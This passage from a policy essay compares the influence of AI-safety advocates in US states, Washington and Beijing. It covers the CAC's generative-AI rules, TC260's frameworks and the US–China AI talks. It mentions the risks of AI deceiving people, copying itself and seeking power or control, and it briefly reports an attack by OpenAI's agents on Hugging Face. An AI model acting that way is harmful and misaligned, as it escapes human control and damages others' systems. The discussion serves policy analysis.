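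Living in a state capital is less clearly worthwhile. The San Francisco groups could reach Sacramento in a day and already knew Wiener from San Francisco. The email experiment with state legislators suggests that offices will at least look at material from strangers. A group could therefore follow several states from one place and send someone to a capital while its legislature is in session.

Washington matters to state advocates because Congress can void state AI laws. Suppose, with invented numbers, that existing state AI laws are worth 100 points and that there is a 30% chance Congress will void them all. A specialist who adds 5 points to a new state law then gains an expected 3.5 points, because the law has a 70% chance of surviving. A specialist in Washington who only defended existing state laws would have to cut the risk of preemption by 3.5 percentage points to match that. One person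 is unlikely to do so when governors, attorneys general and more than 130 organisations are already trying to prevent preemption.

The risk is probably lower after the midterms. If it is now 10%, the state specialist's expected gain rises to 4.5 points, and the Washington specialist has less to prevent. The better reason to work in Washington in 2027 is the chance to strengthen a federal bill, because a national audit requirement would cover developers that no state has yet required to hire an auditor.

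Relationships formed in the states may also be useful in Washington. Wiener and Rutinel take their seats in January, so advocates who helped them write state laws will know two members of Congress even before opening an office in the city.

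## The Chinese case in Beijing

The Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC) normally publishes only a consultation draft and a final text, whereas advocates in Washington or Sacramento can read each version of a bill and see who voted for it. To find out who changed a clause in a Chinese text, a researcher has to compare the two versions, then look for clues in interviews and articles with known publication dates.

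### Whose ideas reach the regulator

In his 2023 paper on how China makes AI rules, Sheehan sorts the influences on a rule into four layers. Events such as the release of ChatGPT create the demand for a rule. Xi Jinping's priorities and Communist Party ideology determine what counts as a problem and which solutions are ruled out. Scholars, journalists, think tanks and companies then argue about solutions. The bureaucracy turns some of their ideas into text. In practice, ideas move back and forth between the layers.

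Xi Jinping intervenes in some policies, but as of 2023 state media had not described him as directing the AI rules. In 2018 he called for AI to be safe, reliable and controllable, and left the details to others. Sheehan thinks specialists had unusual freedom to debate those details because the subject was technical and new, so ministries and state-owned companies had few established interests to defend. He considers the China Academy of Information and Communications Technology (CAICT), a think tank under the industry ministry, and Zhang Linghan, a law professor in Beijing, among the most influential.

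Officials also needed the help. When the CAC first met companies about the algorithms they had to register, its representatives reportedly "displayed little understanding of the technical details", and company staff used metaphors to explain them. The officials have probably learned a good deal since.

The clearest case of a company changing a rule's wording is that of Tencent, a technology company. After Chinese officials became worried about deepfakes, Tencent promoted the more neutral term "deep synthesis", and the CAC used it in the name of its 2022 rule. This is unlikely to be a coincidence, because few people in China and nobody outside it had used the term before, according to Sheehan's 2024 paper. It is less clear that Tencent gained much, because the final rule covers not just deepfakes but AI-generated text, images, audio and video generally. Tencent has its headquarters in Shenzhen,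 almost 2,000 km from Beijing, although it also has offices in the capital.

The other well-documented case is a magazine article about delivery riders. It drew on research by Chinese labour sociologists, so academics can also shape a rule without advising the CAC.

Foreign ideas also reach Chinese drafters. Sheehan found that Chinese academics, companies and state media studied debates abroad, including New York City's rules on algorithmic transparency. Some policy analysts had hoped to learn from the EU's AI Act and found that its delay made it harder for China to regulate first. A foreign safety group might therefore influence a Chinese rule by publishing a workable test or legal clause in Brussels or Washington, without sending anyone to Beijing.

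### The 2023 rules on generative AI

On 11 April 2023, less than five months after ChatGPT's release, the CAC published draft rules for services that generate text, images and other content. Public comments closed in May, and the final Interim Measures followed in July. The China Project's *China sets restrictions on generative AI, but leaves room for innovation* calls the three-month turnaround unusually quick. The earlier rule on recommendation algorithms had taken about four months from public draft to signature, and the deep synthesis rule had taken ten months.

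The table compares the two texts. It also draws on analyses by the law firms Davis Wright Tremaine (2023) and Slaughter and May, and by the International Bar Association.

| Subject | April draft | July final text |
|---|---|---|
| Issuing bodies | CAC alone | CAC and six other agencies |
| Generated content | Must be "true and accurate" | Providers take effective measures to make it more accurate and reliable |
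| Training data | Providers guarantee its truth, accuracy, objectivity and diversity | Providers take effective measures to improve these qualities |
| Research and internal use | No clear exemption | Exempt if the organisation offers no service to the public in China |
| Security assessment | Before any public launch | Only for services that could sway public opinion or mobilise people |
| Prohibited output | Retrain the model within three months to prevent a repeat | Correct the problem and report it, with no fixed deadline |
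| Users' identity | Users must give their real identity | No such clause |
| Political content | Must reflect "Core Socialist Values" | Same |

The accuracy requirements were the hardest for companies to meet. Language models sometimes invent facts, and no developer knew how to prevent this completely, so the draft, read literally, would have made every chatbot illegal. Under the final text, a provider that has made a serious effort can comply even if its chatbot makes mistakes.

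The exemption for research and internal use matters more for severe risks, because a developer can train a dangerous model and let its own staff use it without falling under these rules. Microsoft had asked European governments for a similar exemption in 2023. None of the changes in the table added a duty to test for severe risks.

### Who wanted weaker rules

*China's censors back down on generative AI*, a commentary from MERICS, a German think tank on China, reports that Chinese AI experts had called for major changes to the clauses on training data, and calls the rules among the most heavily amended in the CAC's history. The International Bar Association also attributes the weaker accuracy requirements to commentators' criticism. So the next version contained specific changes that outside experts had asked for.

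Parts of the government also wanted weaker rules. The six agencies that joined the CAC in issuing the final text included the national planning commission and the ministries of science and industry, all of which have reasons to promote AI. The Future of Privacy Forum, a US think tank, noted that the CAC had become less prominent in the final version. Pekingnology, a newsletter on Chinese policy, points out that the final text, unlike the draft, cites the law on scientific and technological progress as part of its legal basis. These changes look more like the work of ministries than of academics worried that the accuracy standard was impossible to meet.

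There was also an economic reason for leniency. In October 2022, the United States had restricted exports of the chips that Chinese companies needed to train large models, and strict domestic rules would have made things harder for those companies. The CAC might have weakened the draft for this reason even if no expert had complained.

The experts' views are also hard to separate from the ministries'. A CAICT researcher who criticised the draft might have been giving his own opinion, the industry ministry's, or that of companies he had talked to. The most defensible conclusion is that domestic experts helped identify which clauses were unworkable, while the decision to relax the rules had broader support.

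### What outsiders cannot see

The CAC does not normally publish the comments it receives or say which ones it accepted. If an adviser removed a clause before the first public draft, no public record shows the change.

Sheehan traces the provisions in a finished rule back to their sources. This can show where a successful idea came from, but not how many similar ideas failed. If twenty scholars each proposed a clause and officials adopted one, tracing that clause would make scholars look influential, even though 95% of their proposals had failed. Advisers he interviewed may also overstate their role, and those who lost an argument in private may prefer not to discuss it.

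Scholars often publish articles during a consultation. A researcher could get better evidence by listing every specific change they requested in these articles and counting how many appeared in the final text. Including the failed requests would avoid the bias towards successful ideas.

### Frontier risks in technical standards

The CAC's early rules mainly concern online content, but the standards committee TC260 has increasingly addressed dangers from the most advanced models. In February 2024, it issued a technical document on security requirements for generative AI. Most of the document deals with training data and prohibited content, but TC260 also tells providers to pay attention to long-term risks, such as models that deceive people, copy themselves or help someone make biological weapons.

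TC260's *AI Safety Governance Framework* of September 2024 went further, warning that AI could one day acquire resources on its own, replicate itself, seek power and try to take control from humans. The second version, published a year later, adds preventing loss of control to its basic principles and proposes grading risks by severity. Neither version is binding, so a company can ignore the warnings without breaking a rule unless a mandatory standard includes them.

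Several Chinese scientists had called for action on these risks before TC260 did. In March 2024, participants in the International Dialogues on AI Safety, a series of meetings between Chinese and foreign scientists, met in Beijing and agreed on "red lines" that no AI system should cross, including copying itself without human approval and seeking power. Six months later, TC260's first framework mentioned the same dangers. But both ideas were already common in international research, so TC260's drafters could have found them without reading the scientists' statement.

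Senior politicians may have done more to bring about the change. In July 2024, two months before the first framework, the Communist Party's Central Committee called for a system to supervise AI safety. In April 2025, Xi told the Politburo, the party's top leadership group, that AI brought unprecedented risks, and called for systems to give early warning and respond to emergencies. Some scientists advise the government and may have influenced those decisions, but nobody outside the leadership can tell whether they did.

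### The missing AI law and the rules for human-like services

According to Sheehan, the State Council announced in June 2023 that it would begin preparing a draft AI law that year. In August 2023, a group at the Chinese Academy of Social Sciences, a state research institution, published its own draft, a model law. It would have required developers to get a permit for AI on a government list. Zhang Linghan and other scholars published a second proposal in March 2024.

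Both groups know the officials involved and gave them text ready to adapt, which is more than most advocates in Brussels manage. But with no comprehensive AI law by late 2026, neither draft has visibly affected a statute. The legislature instead made a much smaller change, amending the Cybersecurity Law. Under the amendment, in force since January 2026, the state is to improve ethical rules for AI and strengthen risk monitoring and assessment. It creates few specific duties for developers.

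The CAC has continued to regulate one type of service at a time. In December 2025, it published draft rules on AI services that imitate human personalities and form emotional bonds with users. The draft would have made providers remind people to take a break after two hours of continuous use, and have staff take over when a user threatened suicide. The final rules took effect on 15 July 2026. The *South China Morning Post* reported that month that ByteDance and Alibaba would disable custom human-like agents as the date approached.

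That is better evidence of a rule changing what companies do than anything in the voluntary frameworks. It is less certain that the change makes people safer, because users may move to other services or lose a companion that helped them. The rules address emotional dependence and self-harm, which are serious problems but different from the loss of control or biological weapons that concern most safety advocates. Still, they suggest that the CAC could change products quickly if it decided to impose a safety requirement.

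### Concordia AI and the scientists' dialogues

Concordia AI, a Beijing organisation founded by Brian Tse in 2020, is the best-known Chinese group working specifically on severe AI risks. It advises companies, publishes reports in English on AI safety in China, and organises safety events at the yearly World AI Conference in Shanghai. In July 2025, Concordia AI and the Shanghai Artificial Intelligence Laboratory, a state-backed research institute, published a framework for managing frontier AI risks. The framework sets "yellow lines", at which a developer should add safeguards, and "red lines" that a model must not cross.

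The partnership may be Concordia's best way to get its ideas into official text, because the laboratory's director, Zhou Bowen, leads TC260's working group on AI security. His staff could use parts of the joint framework in a standard, and engineers at other companies might accept the ideas more readily from a national laboratory than from a small advocacy group. A researcher could test this by checking whether the framework's distinctive thresholds appear in later drafts of TC260's standards.

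The International Dialogues on AI Safety were first held in Britain in October 2023 and later in Beijing, Venice and Shanghai. The Chinese participants have included Andrew Yao, one of the country's most respected computer scientists. The meetings give foreign researchers access to Chinese scientists who can talk to officials, so the foreigners don't have to approach officials themselves. The public statements show what the participants agreed on, but not what they told their governments afterwards.

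In February 2025, several Chinese institutions launched the China AI Safety and Development Association, a counterpart to the AI safety institutes of Britain and other countries. The network includes Tsinghua University, the Shanghai laboratory and CAICT. It represents Chinese expertise abroad and gives foreign institutes someone to contact. Its members were advising officials before it existed, so a member's influence on a rule would not show that the network made a difference.

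| Who | What they did | Public evidence of an effect on official text |
|---|---|---|
| Tencent | Promoted the term "deep synthesis" | Strong: the CAC adopted it as the name of a rule |
| Labour sociologists and journalists | Exposed the treatment of delivery riders | Strong: advisers credited the public outcry |
| Chinese AI experts in 2023 | Criticised the accuracy requirements | Moderate: the CAC weakened them, but ministries also had reasons to want this |
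| Scholars who drafted an AI law | Published complete bills | None so far, because there is no such law |
| International Dialogues on AI Safety | Agreed on red lines | Weak: similar ideas appeared in TC260's framework |
| Concordia AI | Wrote a risk framework with a state-backed laboratory | None apparent |
| China AI Safety and Development Association | Connected existing institutions | None apparent |

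The groups in the bottom rows may still have had influence. Concordia could have persuaded an official in private and kept quiet because claiming credit might embarrass the official. But that explanation could excuse any lack of results, so a donor should ask for more specific evidence, such as a dated memo that an independent reviewer can confidentially compare with later drafts.

### What foreign organisations can do in China

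Under a law in force since 2017, an overseas non-governmental organisation that wants a representative office in Beijing must find an approved Chinese body to sponsor it and then register with the police. Without an office, it can run a temporary activity for up to a year through a Chinese partner, which normally has to notify the police at least 15 days ahead. The law bars foreign organisations from carrying out or funding political activities but does not define them precisely. A foreign group might be allowed to train engineers to test models but not to campaign for a new AI law.

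Foreigners also usually need an invitation or a Chinese host to meet officials, and they have no equivalent of a European Parliament assistant whom they can call about an amendment.

Chinese partners take more risk than the foreigners do. A foreign researcher who offends an official may lose her visa, while her Chinese partner may lose a job, research funding or permission to travel. In 2023 China widened its definition of espionage to cover more documents and data related to national security, so even a harmless request for test results on a Chinese model could worry the person who receives it. Foreign groups may have to avoid publishing their partners' names or contributions, which makes their influence harder to check.

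Contact with China can also cause trouble at home. In November 2026, Jensen Huang resigned as chief executive of Nvidia amid a scandal over his relationship with a businesswoman whom, according to press reports, US security services suspected of being a Chinese intelligence asset. China's foreign ministry called the accusations groundless, and *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (The Straits Times, 2026) quotes Nvidia as saying that its board had no reason to believe company secrets had been compromised. The case did not involve safety research, but it may make politicians who followed it more suspicious of an American charity that works with a Chinese state laboratory.

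### A researcher, an office or a dialogue abroad

A Chinese researcher in Beijing has the best chance of affecting a rule. She can write in the language of the draft, suggest wording before the public consultation and, if an agency invites her to advise it, read internal discussion papers. She also knows which arguments are politically acceptable. But she can't openly oppose the leadership, and she depends on officials continuing to consult her. If CAC officials want to promote the AI industry, they may ask her how to make a safety test cheaper, not whether to make it stricter.

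Staff of a foreign organisation in Beijing can build trust with researchers, notice policy changes early and correct misunderstandings about foreign safety work. They are unlikely to affect binding text directly, and they need money for lawyers and registration before they can do much. A Beijing office makes most sense for a group that wants technical exchange over many years. To get a particular clause into next year's standard, a group would probably do better to give its research to a Chinese expert already on the committee.

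Meetings outside China are cheaper and let participants speak more freely, but only work if the right people can attend. In early 2025, the *Wall Street Journal* reported that Chinese authorities had told leading AI researchers and entrepreneurs to avoid visiting the United States. Travel to a third country may be easier, and organisers can also alternate with meetings in China, as the International Dialogues have done. Chinese participants still have to convey an agreement reached in Venice to an official in Beijing, who may never learn where the idea came from.

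The overseas NGO law prevents most foreign donors from freely funding Chinese researchers to influence legislation, so their choice is between supporting exchanges and paying for an office. Exchanges cost less to stop if politics change, but a week of meetings gives participants little help when officials later reject their first proposal and ask for another.

### Talks between the two governments

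In autumn 2026, the US and Chinese governments began to discuss AI risks directly. China Daily's *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues* (2026) reported on 21 September that officials had discussed AI during trade consultations. At a summit in Washington later that week, Presidents Trump and Xi agreed to hold a regular dialogue on AI and set up a channel for warning each other about AI incidents. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both governments' announcements, which are almost identical except that the Trump administration calls AI "super intelligence".

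In September 2024, scientists at the International Dialogues meeting in Venice had called for something similar, international agreements on preparing for AI emergencies. But the two governments acted after a summer of security incidents, including the attack by OpenAI's agents on Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. The incidents explain the timing better than the scientists' call does, although the earlier meetings may have given officials a proposal to use.

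US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said on 10 November that he also expected the two sides to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release. Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. The next day, Bessent told CNBC that they had agreed on human involvement in military decisions that use AI. VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* notes that the agreement did not appear in any written statement from the talks. China's public account was more general. According to Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026), Xi said the countries should work together against AI's safety risks and always keep AI under human control.

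Bessent's description of the agreement is ambiguous. In the interview, quoted in AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026), he first said that humans should be involved in "any military decisions" that AI makes, then that AI should not act autonomously in "major military actions". A ship's defence system that automatically shoots down an incoming missile would violate the first version but perhaps not the second. TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* reports that neither government has explained how anyone would monitor compliance.

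The incident channel is also unfinished. Two days before the Shenzhen meeting, EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) reported that public statements did not say who would staff it or what would happen after a warning. It is unclear whether officials held the separate exchange promised for November. Chris McGuire, a former US National Security Council official quoted in VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel*, thinks September's limited results may be close to the most the two countries can agree on for now. The United States tightened its restrictions on Chinese access to advanced chips three days before the presidents met. The presidents are due to meet again in Miami in mid-December.

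Advocates may find it easier to influence the channel through domestic law than through the talks. Paul Triolo, a consultant on Chinese technology policy quoted by VOA, says both governments would first need rules that make major AI companies report serious incidents to them. In the United States, only state laws so far require this of frontier developers, so a warning from Washington to Beijing could begin with a report that a company had to send to California.
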